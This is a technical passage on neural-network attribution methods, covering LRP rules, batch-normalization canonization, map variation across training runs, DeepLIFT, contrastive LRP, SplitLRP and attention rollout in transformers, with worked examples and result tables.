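The singular values of a single layer can change even when the function and the maps do not. In the two-input network, multiplying the incoming weights of u1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises σ1/σ2 for the first layer from 2.6 to about 20. The ratios that Sixt and colleagues computed for the plain weights of VGG-16 therefore depend partly on how training scaled the neurons. PatternAttribution's matrices W ⊙ A do not have this problem, because rescaling a neuron changes its weights and patterns by reciprocal factors. Some of the difference that Sixt and colleagues found between W and W ⊙ A could therefore come from the scale of the neurons.

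The constant ε in LRP-ε breaks the invariance because it does not scale with the neuron's sum. If a neuron's sum is 2 and ε is 0.1, the neuron passes on 2/2.1, or 95%, of its relevance. After rescaling by c = 0.01, its sum is 0.02 and it passes on only 17%. For a very small ε, this matters only for neurons with sums close to zero.

### Splitting and merging layers

Two layers with no activation function between them are equivalent to one. If the first has the matrix A and the second has the matrix B, the merged layer has the matrix BA. The gradient is the same in both forms, since (BA)ᵀ = AᵀBᵀ.

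For basic LRP, let z_i = Σ_j a_ij h_j be the values between the layers and y = Σ_i b_i z_i the output. Passing the relevance y back through both layers gives

R_j = Σ_i (a_ij h_j / z_i)(b_i z_i / y) y = Σ_i b_i a_ij h_j

The intermediate values z_i cancel, and the result is the contribution of input j in the merged layer.

Under the z+ rule they do not cancel. The denominator for neuron i contains only its positive contributions, but the value z_i that it sends to the next layer also includes the negative ones. The two-input network at (1, 1) shows the consequence. Both ReLUs are open, so its layers act as a pair of linear layers whose merged matrix is

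W_2 W_1 = (1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

Merging the layers first lets the two routes from x2 cancel before the z+ rule can discard the negative one.

If there are no negative contributions, the z+ rule is the same as basic LRP, and splitting a layer doesn't change the z+ map. Adding a layer whose matrix is the identity doesn't change it either. The map can change when routes with opposite signs connect an input to the output.

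For a single image, the masks are fixed, so we could merge the whole network into one linear layer. The z+ rule would then return only the positive entries of gradient ⊙ input, rescaled to add up to the logit (leaving out biases). A z+ map therefore depends on how many layers the software merges before it applies the rule. Users rarely choose this number deliberately, because it follows from the network's code.

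### Batch normalization and canonization

Batch normalization makes this a practical problem. During training, it uses the mean and spread of each batch, but in a finished network these are constants. It then computes

γ (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. This is a linear layer with a bias, usually next to a convolution or a dense layer. The formulas for merging them appear in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* by Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020). If the normalization comes between a layer and its ReLU, the merged layer has the weights and bias

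w′ = γ w/σ  and  b′ = β + γ (b − μ)/σ

The merged network gives the same outputs, but its LRP maps can be very different. Take a neuron with inputs h = (1, 1) and weights (3, −1), so that z = 2. Let γ = −1, μ = 3, σ = 1 and β = 0. The normalized value is −(2 − 3) = 1, and the first input lowers it while the second raises it. Under the z+ rule, a relevance of 1 can reach the inputs in three ways:

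- If the software skips the normalization, all the relevance goes to the first input, and the result is (1, 0).
- If the normalization counts as a layer of its own, z contributes −2 and the constant contributes 3. The constant takes all the relevance, and the inputs get (0, 0).
- If the software merges the layers, the weights become (−3, 1) and the bias becomes 3. The second input gets 1/4 and the bias takes the rest, so the inputs get (0, 0.25).

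Only the merged version gives credit to the input that raises the neuron's value, while skipping the normalization gives all the credit to the input that lowers it. The effect is milder when γ is positive, because merging then multiplies all the neuron's weights by the same positive factor. The inputs keep their proportions, and only the bias's share changes.

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with skipping on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They judged the merged maps to be better in convolutional networks. In dense networks with batch normalization, both methods produced maps that highlighted the whole centre of the image, although the networks classified about 97% to 98% of the digits correctly. They called these maps unusable.

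They judged the maps by eye, expecting a good one to mark the contours and important shapes that a person would notice. This is weak evidence, because guided backpropagation can draw such contours even with random weights. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) therefore replaced visual judgement with quantitative measures. Canonization restructures a network into an equivalent one to which the established LRP rules apply, and the standard example is merging batch normalization. By these measures too, canonization improved rule-based attributions for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with batch normalization.

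Canonization rewrites networks in a standard form, so networks that differ only in the arbitrary choice of how their code separates linear layers get the same map. It does not make LRP implementation invariant, because two equivalent networks with different ReLU layers can still get different maps, as the one-layer and two-layer versions of y = x1 do. A published LRP result for a network with batch normalization is hard to reproduce unless the researchers report how they treated the batch normalization layers.

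### Training the same network again

Two networks from separate training runs almost never compute exactly the same function, even if they have the same design, training data and accuracy, so implementation invariance does not require their maps to match. Similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients either. For example, the functions x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the first has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11.

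In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much maps vary between training runs. In their main experiment, they trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes. The networks differed only in their random initial weights and in random choices during training, such as batch order. All reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy on the validation images.

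For each image, the researchers computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every pixel's score over the 30 networks. They divided the length of μ by the length of σ, treating both as vectors. This signal-to-noise ratio is 1 when the part the maps share is as large as the variation between them. The table shows the average ratio on Imagenette for three designs. SHAP is a method based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the input.

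| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| GradCAM, late layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |

A ratio s corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly s²/(1 + s²) between the maps of two separately trained networks. The similarity is about 0.26 for the gradient maps of ResNet-18 and 0.13 for SHAP. In some of the researchers' hand-picked examples, the highlighted areas of two networks hardly overlapped.

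GradCAM has the highest ratios, but the comparison may be biased in its favor. Its final ReLU removes negative scores, so the scores cannot cancel in the mean. Even unrelated maps would have a ratio of 1.73 if their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A GradCAM ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that the networks agree.

Woerl and colleagues also tested possible causes of the variation. Starting every ResNet-18 from the same initial weights raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so random choices during training matter too. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave 0.79, which suggests fast training was not the main cause. Replacing batch normalization with another kind made almost no difference.

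On Fashion MNIST, the researchers varied the design of small networks and trained 20 copies of each design. Wider layers raised the ratio, more layers lowered it, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. Depth and ReLUs also cause shattered gradients, but the researchers did not test whether this is connected to the lower ratio.

### Averaging over networks

As a remedy, Woerl and colleagues tested training many networks and averaging their maps. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks multiply it by about 5.5 and 50 networks by about 7. That raises the ratio above 1 for every method in the table, but it requires training the network dozens of times.

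The average of several networks' gradients is the gradient of their average logit, so the averaged map explains an ensemble that averages its members' logits, not any single network. This is useful to a researcher who wants to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth and has no particular interest in one network. It is much less useful to an engineer who needs to find out why the network in use misclassified an image, because the features peculiar to that network may be the cause.

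*Shining a light into the black box of AI systems*, a news item from BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes NoiseGrad, a method that requires less computation and adds random noise to the weights of a trained network. The altered copies all stay close to one trained network, so there is little reason to expect them to vary as much as separately trained networks.

Another option is to smooth each map. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) prove an upper bound on how much replacing one training example can change a map. For SmoothGrad, this bound shrinks as the method adds more noise to the image, but their bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient map grows in proportion to the noise. More smoothing is therefore likely to make a map more stable but less faithful to the network's gradient. Upper bounds alone cannot establish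 this, but their experiments support it. When they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, the networks' SmoothGrad maps of a test image were more alike than their gradient maps, but the SmoothGrad maps could differ considerably from the gradient maps.

The results of Woerl and colleagues suggest that the gain is not reliable. Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients raised the ratio for all three designs on CIFAR-10 but lowered it for all three on Imagenette, though by only 0.001 for VGG-19.

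Coarser properties of maps seem to vary less. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides maps into regions and correlates the regions' scores between models. It retrained ResNet-50 and Inception v3 with different random seeds and found that these correlations stayed fairly stable, although individual maps can vary. *CASE* (2025) reports a similar result for class sensitivity. It trained DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100 with five seeds, found that the maps differed clearly between classes each time, and attributed this to the network's design. Two training runs may therefore produce maps that highlight different pixels but depend on the class to a similar degree.

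### Changing only the last layer

Maps can also differ between networks that share all their weights except those of the last layer. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only a new classification layer, using either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is computed from softmax probabilities, which depend on all the logits together, while binary cross-entropy is computed separately for each class.

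Cross-entropy does not fully determine the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the image. For example, two classes with logits x1 and x2 have the same probabilities as two classes with logits x1 + x2 and 2x2, but the gradient of the first logit is (1, 0) in one case and (1, 1) in the other. Matching probabilities are therefore not enough to make even the gradient invariant. The logits must also match, or the map must explain the difference between two logits.

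Gairola and colleagues compared LRP maps for two classification layers that give the same probabilities for every image. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured the share of a map's positive relevance that fell on the photograph of the explained class. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other. Someone with access to a network's weights can also alter them to change its maps while keeping its predictions nearly the same.

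Unlike softmax cross-entropy, binary cross-entropy changes when the same constant is added to every logit, since a positive constant increases the loss on the wrong classes. Layers trained with binary cross-entropy gave maps that were more concentrated on the right object across several kinds of pre-training, network designs and attribution methods. The two objectives produce different functions, so implementation invariance does not require their maps to match. Better localisation does not prove that a map is more faithful, because a network may use the background.

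The large differences between the LRP maps also suggest that, with the rules and networks Gairola and colleagues used, the chain below the last layer had not collapsed to rank 1. With a single linear layer on top, most attribution maps are weighted sums of the maps for the neurons just below it, and replacing that layer changes only the weights. If the chain had collapsed to rank 1, those maps would all have shared one pattern, and a new last layer could at most have changed the final map's size and sign.

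## Which changes to the rules keep the later layers in the map?

Non-negative chains collapse because they can only average signals, so a rule that keeps the later layers in the map has to pass back negative relevance. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, which differ in where the negative values enter the chain and whether the network's weights determine their size.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the logit for an input and the logit for a reference input, such as a black or blurred image. Sixt and colleagues describe its backward pass as two signals, r⁺ and r⁻, for positive and negative contributions. At each linear layer, an input whose value is above its reference value receives

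r⁺ (new) = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺ + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻

where W⁺ contains only the layer's positive weights and W⁻ only its negative weights. Inputs below their reference value follow a matching rule. The second term lets the negative signal alter the positive one.

In the two-input network at x = (1, 1), we use zero as the reference and start both signals at 1. Hidden unit u1 has a positive weight to the output and receives 1, while u2 has a negative weight and receives −1. The first layer has only positive weights, so x1 receives 1 and x2 receives 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct.

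Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange by propagating the positive signal only through W⁺ and the negative signal only through W⁻. In the example, the −1 at u2 then belongs to the negative signal, which disappears because the first layer has no negative weights to carry it. The positive signal still reaches both inputs through u1, and the map becomes (1, 1).

In a deep network, the two signals now have separate chains of matrices. The positive chain contains only non-negative matrices, so the rank-1 theorem applies to it. The theorem also applies to the negative chain, which contains only non-positive matrices, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. This explains why the altered method converged in trained networks.

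DeepLIFT avoids the collapse largely because it changes the gradient's chain very little. In a ReLU network without biases, with a zero reference and the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules for ReLUs, the map is gradient ⊙ input.

### LRP with α and β

LRP-αβ keeps negative contributions but treats them separately from positive ones:

R_(l−1) = (α Z_l⁺ − β Z_l⁻) R_l

Z_l⁺ contains each input's share of a neuron's positive contributions, and Z_l⁻ contains each input's share of the negative ones. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write the condition α − β = 1 as α + β = 1. Their β is therefore negative, but the rule is the same.

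Some negative entries are not enough to stop a chain of matrices from converging. Sixt and colleagues drew matrices of normally distributed numbers, multiplied the positive entries by α and the negative ones by β, and found that the chains still converged when β was below 4.

A rough calculation shows why so much negative weight is needed. If α = β + 1, the entries average about 0.4 for any β. In a layer of n neurons, this average stretches one fixed direction by about 0.4n. The random part of the entries stretches a typical signal by about s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the entries. The fixed direction therefore grows relative to the rest by a factor of about 0.4√n/s per layer. With 512 neurons, this factor is about 15 for β = 0, 6 for β = 1 and 2 for β = 4. With 64 neurons and β = 4, it is about 0.7, so the fixed direction no longer dominates. Wide layers thus need more negative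 weight than narrow ones.

The results for trained networks fit this picture. The most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, still converged. Setting α = 5 and β = 4 weakened convergence, mainly on VGG-16, but made the maps noisier. The noise is probably there because the final map is what remains after large amounts of positive and negative relevance cancel. With these values, a neuron with contributions of both signs turns one unit of relevance into 5 positive and 4 negative units, so the absolute total can grow up to ninefold at every layer.

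Whatever the values of α and β, the rule also fails to reflect the size of the negative weights. It normalises the negative contributions separately, so β determines how much negative relevance a neuron passes on. The table compares maps of the two-input network at (1, 1) for weights of −1 and −0.1 from u2 to the output, rescaled so that the first score is 1.

| Rule | Weight −1 | Weight −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
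| Gradient ⊙ input | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| DeepLIFT | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| DeepLIFT, signals separated | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| z+ rule | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | (1, −0.6) | (1, −0.6) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.92) |

With α = 2 and β = 1, the first map is right by coincidence. The second map gives x2 no credit, although x2 now contributes almost as much as x1.

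LRP-γ, a rule that *Hidden Monotonicity* uses as a baseline, comes closer. It is basic LRP with each positive weight multiplied by 1 + γ, so it approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. Positive and negative contributions share one denominator, so a weak negative weight has a weak effect. This example can't show how fast the rule's chain converges in a trained network.

### Using different rules in different layers

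Composite LRP applies basic LRP to the dense layers near the output and LRP-αβ, usually with α = 1 or 2, to the convolutional layers. At the input it often uses a flat rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs. This combination is meant to keep the signs in the dense layers, where classification happens, and to avoid the noise of basic LRP in the many convolutional layers.

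This restores some sensitivity on VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues followed random signals back through the network and found that they stayed distinct in the three dense layers but began to converge in the convolutions. There, the signals converge mostly within each grid position, so the dense layers still determine how much relevance each position receives.

Suppose the convolutional part has converged to the pattern (0.6, 0.4) at one position and (0.3, 0.7) at another. If one class sends 0.9 of its relevance to the first position and 0.1 to the second, its map is (0.54, 0.36) and (0.03, 0.07). If another class sends 0.2 and 0.8, its map is (0.12, 0.08) and (0.24, 0.56). The two maps are bright in different regions, but the proportions within each region are the same. Such maps can separate a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but they may highlight the same whiskers and ears for two breeds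 of cat, which wouldn't explain why the network chose one breed over the other.

On ResNet-50, composite LRP did not prevent convergence across the whole image. This network has only one dense layer. Its average pooling gives every position in the last grid the same gradient, and its last convolutions mix relevance across that small grid.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured what share of a map's positive relevance fell inside the bounding box of the explained object, and multiplied it by the image's area divided by the box's area. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC images, which can show several classes, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one labelled class each. They did not test a ResNet.

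| Method | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Basic LRP | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| α = 2, β = 1 in every layer | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 1.486 | 1.609 |

The measure assumes that the networks rely on the object instead of its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the logit more.

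The large gain on PASCAL VOC is the more relevant result here because the researchers explained each class in an image separately, so a map that ignores the class does badly when another object is present. On ImageNet, the composite rule with α = 1 scored practically the same as using α = 2, β = 1 in every layer. Without the adjustment for box size, guided backpropagation put 71.0% of its positive relevance inside the box, more than three of the four composite variants did.

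These results don't conflict with those of Sixt and colleagues. A bounding box tests only whether the right region is bright, which the dense layers can still control, so a map can score well even if the detail inside the box has nothing to do with the class.

### Subtracting one map from another

Contrastive methods leave most of the chain alone and compare two maps. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* introduced contrastive LRP, which computes

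R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

R is the z+ map for the explained class (with a special rule for the first layer), and R_dual is a map for its opposite. The opposite can be constructed either by spreading the class's score evenly over all other classes or by reversing the signs of the explained class's weights in the last layer. Both maps start from the same total relevance, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction. In the version that Sixt and colleagues analyse, the software divides each map by its sum instead.

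Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the subtraction inside the last dense layer:

r = (Z⁺ − N⁺) m_k

Here m_k selects the class, Z⁺ is the usual z+ matrix, and N⁺ is the same matrix computed from the negated weights. The result contains negative entries, and the ordinary rule propagates it through the remaining layers.

The remaining layers act on both signals with the same matrix C. Because the backward pass is linear, subtracting the maps is the same as subtracting the signals first:

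C s_k − C s_dual = C (s_k − s_dual)

A contrastive map is the difference between the two maps, so it would be zero everywhere if C had fully converged. It therefore contains only the information that the chain has not yet lost.

In the 2 × 2 example that illustrated the collapse, the maps of the two classes differ by only about (0.008, −0.008) after four layers. The software then removes negative scores and rescales the rest, which turns this difference into (1, 0). After ten layers, the difference is about 0.000006, but the rescaled map is still (1, 0), so the viewer can't tell how small the difference was. After about fourteen layers, the difference is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

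The subtraction also doesn't stop the collapse. It removes the pattern that all classes share, and the strongest remaining pattern then increasingly dominates the differences. In a deep enough chain, each class's contrastive map would be either the positive or the negative part of this second pattern.

Sixt and colleagues report that contrastive LRP gives maps similar to the tiny difference between the z+ maps for the Persian cat and the King Charles spaniel. They conclude that the convergence problem remains, and that contrastive excitation backpropagation would again become insensitive to the class in a network with more dense layers.

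Tests of contrastive LRP found that small differences can still be meaningful. In photographs with a zebra and an elephant, VGG-16's ordinary LRP maps highlighted both animals for either class, while the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal that matched the class. For a picture of a toyshop, LRP gave nearly the same map for eight neurons of the first dense layer, but contrastive LRP linked some of them to particular toys, such as a lion or a gorilla. Covering the highlighted patch for one neuron often reduced that neuron's activation more than the others'. This is good evidence because it checks the maps against the network's response.

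In another test, they covered the 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest score and measured the drop in the correct class's activation. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for the first contrastive version. On the deeper VGG-16, the gain was much smaller, from 0.371 to 0.384. Guided backpropagation produced the largest drop on VGG-16, 0.448, which suggests that this test is a poor measure of class sensitivity.

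The developers acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps, and that the maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense. Maps that differ between classes can also be incorrect. In the two-input network, contrastive excitation backpropagation gives (0.5, −0.5) whether the negative weight is −1 or −0.1. When the weight is −0.1, x2 raises the output, but the map shows it as negative evidence.

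*EVO-LRP* (2025) combines relevance maps tuned for different quality measures and subtracts a map for all classes to isolate what is specific to one class. It then caps the most extreme 1% of scores at each end. The maps look sharper and less noisy than the standard ones, but the subtraction has the same limitations as in contrastive LRP.

### Splitting the network into two monotone parts

*Hidden Monotonicity* changes the network's form instead of subtracting finished maps. It rewrites a trained ReLU network as f = g − h, where neither g nor h has any negative weights. Each can therefore only rise when its inputs rise, which is what monotone means here. The step that makes this possible is the identity

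ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Each activation becomes a pair of numbers, g and h, whose difference g − h is the original value. A negative weight swaps the roles of the two numbers, so the network subtracts only at the end. The two-input network at (1, 1) has g = 2 and h = 1, so its output is still 1.

SplitLRP passes relevance back through this split network, starting from g. In the example, g depends only on u1, so the map is (1, 1), which leaves out the cancellation between g and h. Starting from h would give (0, 1), and subtracting that from (1, 1) would give the correct map, (1, 0).

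The table shows how similar the maps stayed when the researchers randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, with ranges over the settings they tested.

| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| SplitCAM | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677–0.795 | 0.149–0.711 | 0.091–0.306 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
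| Gradient ⊙ input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |

SplitLRP's maps kept almost exactly the same ranking of pixels. Their lower SSIM may come only from a change in the overall size of the scores. Multiplying every score by 2.6 leaves both correlations at 1 but lowers SSIM to about 0.45.

The researchers blame exploding gradients, which they say arise because the split network has no negative weights and make changes in the last layers insignificant by comparison. But LRP normalises relevance at every layer, as they note, so the scores cannot explode. The rank-1 theorem explains the result more directly. Without negative weights, basic LRP on the split network is practically the z+ rule, so its chain should converge. Even the maps taken at a late convolutional layer, which skip most of the chain, kept a rank correlation of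 0.999.

SplitGrad and SplitCAM use the gradients of the split network, and SplitCAM also multiplies them by activations. To stop the gradients from exploding, both methods subtract a multiple of the product of all the later layers' absolute weights. If the multiplier is 0, the gradient stays non-negative, and if it is 0.5, the result is proportional to the original network's gradient. The researchers mostly used 0.3 or 0.4.

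This subtraction brings negative values back into the chain, and the results depend heavily on it. With a multiple of 0.35, SplitGrad's highest score at one late layer fell on the object in 95.6% of images. Without the subtraction, the figure was only 40.1%, below the 45.8% for random maps. A larger multiple, which brings the method closer to the ordinary gradient, also made the maps more sensitive to the last layers. For SplitCAM at an intermediate layer, the rank correlation after randomization fell from 0.389 to 0.096 when the multiple rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

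The researchers state that SplitCAM and SplitGrad depend more strongly on the weights than every baseline they tested. Their figures support this only for SSIM. Both methods changed less than the gradient, gradient ⊙ input and DeepLIFT when measured by HOG, and the order of the methods by rank correlation depends on the setting.

They also trained networks on MNIST that have the form g − h from the start, with h receiving the inverted image, in which blank pixels have the value 1. The gradient of g highlights strokes that are present, and the gradient of h highlights missing strokes, which gradient ⊙ input cannot do. A dense network of this kind reached a median accuracy of 98.58%, compared with 98.39% for an ordinary one, but the convolutional version's accuracy fell from 99.19% to 98.17%.

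## Does the same dependence appear in transformers?

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, also pass signals through long chains of matrices, but they recompute some of those matrices for every input. A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, each with its own vector. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and makes one token from each. It usually adds a classification token, and the classifier uses only that token's final vector.

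Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write out the calculation in an attention layer. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The product of token i's query and token j's key is a score, and the softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Token i's output is the weighted sum of the values:

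o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Most attention layers have several heads, which run in parallel with separate matrices. An MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, follows each attention layer. Skip connections add the output of each attention layer and each MLP to the token's previous vector.

| Step | Kind of operation |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values, output of the heads | Products with trained matrices |
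| Scores, weighted sum of values | Products of two quantities that both depend on the input |
| Softmax | Exponential of each score, then division by the total |
| Layer normalization | Recentring and rescaling of each token's vector, then an element-wise product with trained factors |
| MLP | Products with trained matrices and an element-wise activation function, in many language models also an element-wise product with a second vector (a gate) |

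Attention weights are never negative, but the values and the trained matrices contain both positive and negative entries. Whether an attribution method stops reflecting the later layers depends largely on which of these it multiplies together.

### Attention rollout is a non-negative chain

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), on the assumption that the layers mix the input tokens linearly, in proportion to these weights. It averages the weights over the heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

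R = ½(I + A_L) … ½(I + A_2) · ½(I + A_1)

Row i of R is the map for token i. These maps correlated better with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens than raw attention weights did.

These matrices have non-negative entries and each row sums to 1, so the argument about non-negative chains applies with rows in place of columns. The Dobrushin coefficient κ of a matrix is half the sum of the absolute differences between its two most different rows, so it is 1 if those rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are the same. Adding a layer with coefficient κ multiplies the largest difference between rows by at most κ.

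*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses this coefficient to show when a rollout is close to rank 1. If κ(R) is small, every row of R lies within 2κ(R) of one common row, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Once all the rows are identical, later layers can only average them, so those layers' attention weights no longer affect the map.

This convergence removes differences between tokens. Rollout also can't distinguish between classes, even in a single-layer network, because it ignores the values, the MLPs and the classifier. It estimates each patch's contribution to the classification token regardless of which class has the highest logit (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). An image's rollout map is therefore the same for "cat" and "dog".

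### How the skip connection changes the speed

Suppose every layer has the attention matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Its coefficient is 0.3, so four layers shrink the difference between the rows to 0.3⁴, or 0.008. Averaging this matrix with the identity gives the rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.8), whose coefficient is 0.65. Four layers now leave a difference of 0.18, and it takes about eleven to reach 0.008.

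κ(½(I + A)) is at most ½(1 + κ(A)). Biccari and colleagues also prove a lower limit close to ½ when there are many tokens, so a single layer of a rollout can reduce the largest difference by little more than half.

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out when the upper bound is exact. Among the pairs of tokens whose rows differ most, there must be one in which each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other token attends to it. The example meets this condition, since 0.7 is more than 0.4 and 0.6 is more than 0.3.

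When the condition fails, the identity matrix can even cause a collapse. If two tokens attend only to each other, the attention matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Repeatedly multiplying this matrix by itself swaps the rows back and forth, so they never converge. Averaging it with the identity gives two rows of (0.5, 0.5), so the rows are identical after one layer.

Trained networks mostly behave like the first example. Rola tested the condition on each input at each layer, leaving out special tokens such as the classification token. It held in essentially all cases for DINOv2, a family of image transformers trained without labels, and for the language models RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It held in 91% of cases for the image classifier DeiT-B, 64% for ViT-B/16, and only 11% to 44% for a transformer for tabular data. Random attention matrices met it 24% to 30% of the time. In DINOv2 and the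 two language models, the skip connection therefore slows the convergence of each layer as much as the bound allows.

Even so, Rola measured a coefficient of only 0.0022 for the whole 24-layer rollout of DINOv2-L, or an average factor of about 0.77 per layer. The maps of any two tokens therefore differ in at most 0.22% of their total weight. In an image with 256 patches, the average patch holds about 0.4% of the weight, so a single patch could still look different if the whole difference fell on it, but the maps as a whole must be nearly the same.

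The tokens of DINOv2-L itself remain distinct. The collapse comes from the attribution method, which leaves out the operations that keep them apart.

Biccari and colleagues measured the same tendency in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other medical variables. The rollouts of the trained networks contracted more strongly with depth. The common row still differed between trained and randomly initialised networks, so it depends on the weights even though it hardly depends on the token. Biccari and colleagues warn that rank-1 structure alone is not evidence of learning. Their rankings of the variables agreed only weakly with those from a gradient-based approximation to SHAP, except for some near the top.

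In models that generate text, rollout should converge to a particularly uninformative row, with all the weight on the first token. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. With two tokens, a typical attention matrix might have the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Averaging with the identity changes the second row to (0.25, 0.75), so the second token keeps three quarters of its weight in each layer. After 24 such layers, it has 0.1% left, and the rest is on the first token. Longer texts should show the same drift towards the first token, at a speed that depends on the attention weights.

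*DEX-AR* (2026) uses rollout as a baseline for vision-language models of this kind. It takes the last token's row, keeps only the image patches' scores, and rescales them. If the first token is not an image patch, the rescaled map does not show how much weight has shifted to that token.

### When the tokens themselves become identical

*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proves that the forward pass collapses in a network built only from attention layers. The output approaches a rank-1 matrix in which all tokens have the same vector. The proof writes the output as a sum over paths that each pass through one head per layer. Along each path, the tokens mix through a product of non-negative matrices whose rows sum to 1, as in rollout.

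The convergence is doubly exponential, meaning that it accelerates. Attention weights depend on the tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, their rows of attention weights do too, and the next layer mixes the tokens more thoroughly. A rollout of a trained network lacks this feedback if the tokens stay distinct, so its convergence should be only exponential at most layers.

The theorem doesn't cover trained transformers with skip connections and MLPs. Skip connections, for example, create a path that bypasses every attention layer and leaves each token unchanged. We can also infer little from the theorem about whether a saliency map depends on the class. Suppose all tokens end with the same vector (2, 1), and two classes have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, and their gradients start in different directions. The network has lost the differences between positions,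 but it can still distinguish the classes, and its gradient maps can still differ between them.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

A large attention weight does not guarantee a large effect on the output. Gradient-weighted attention, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a response to this criticism, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a common version, each layer's matrix is

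I + average over heads of [A ⊙ ∇A]⁺

where ∇A contains the gradients of the chosen class's logit, and the superscript sets negative entries to zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) developed a related method that combines attention gradients with LRP.

Since o_i is the sum of A_ij v_j over j, the gradient with respect to A_ij is the dot product of v_j and the gradient with respect to o_i. The element-wise product multiplies this gradient by A_ij, which gives a first-order approximation of the contribution of token j's value to the logit, with the attention weights held fixed.

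Suppose the classification token attends to two patches with weights (0.5, 0.5), and the gradients are (1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "dog". Multiplying the weights by the gradients gives (0.5, −0.5) for "cat" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "dog". Setting the negative entries to zero leaves only the first patch relevant to "cat" and only the second relevant to "dog", whereas rollout scores the two patches equally for both classes.

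The matrices in this chain have no negative entries, so the chain too can converge to rank 1. But the class affects every matrix through its gradients, whereas under the z+ rule the class enters only at the far end. Even a fully converged chain of gradient-weighted matrices can therefore have a different common pattern for each class.

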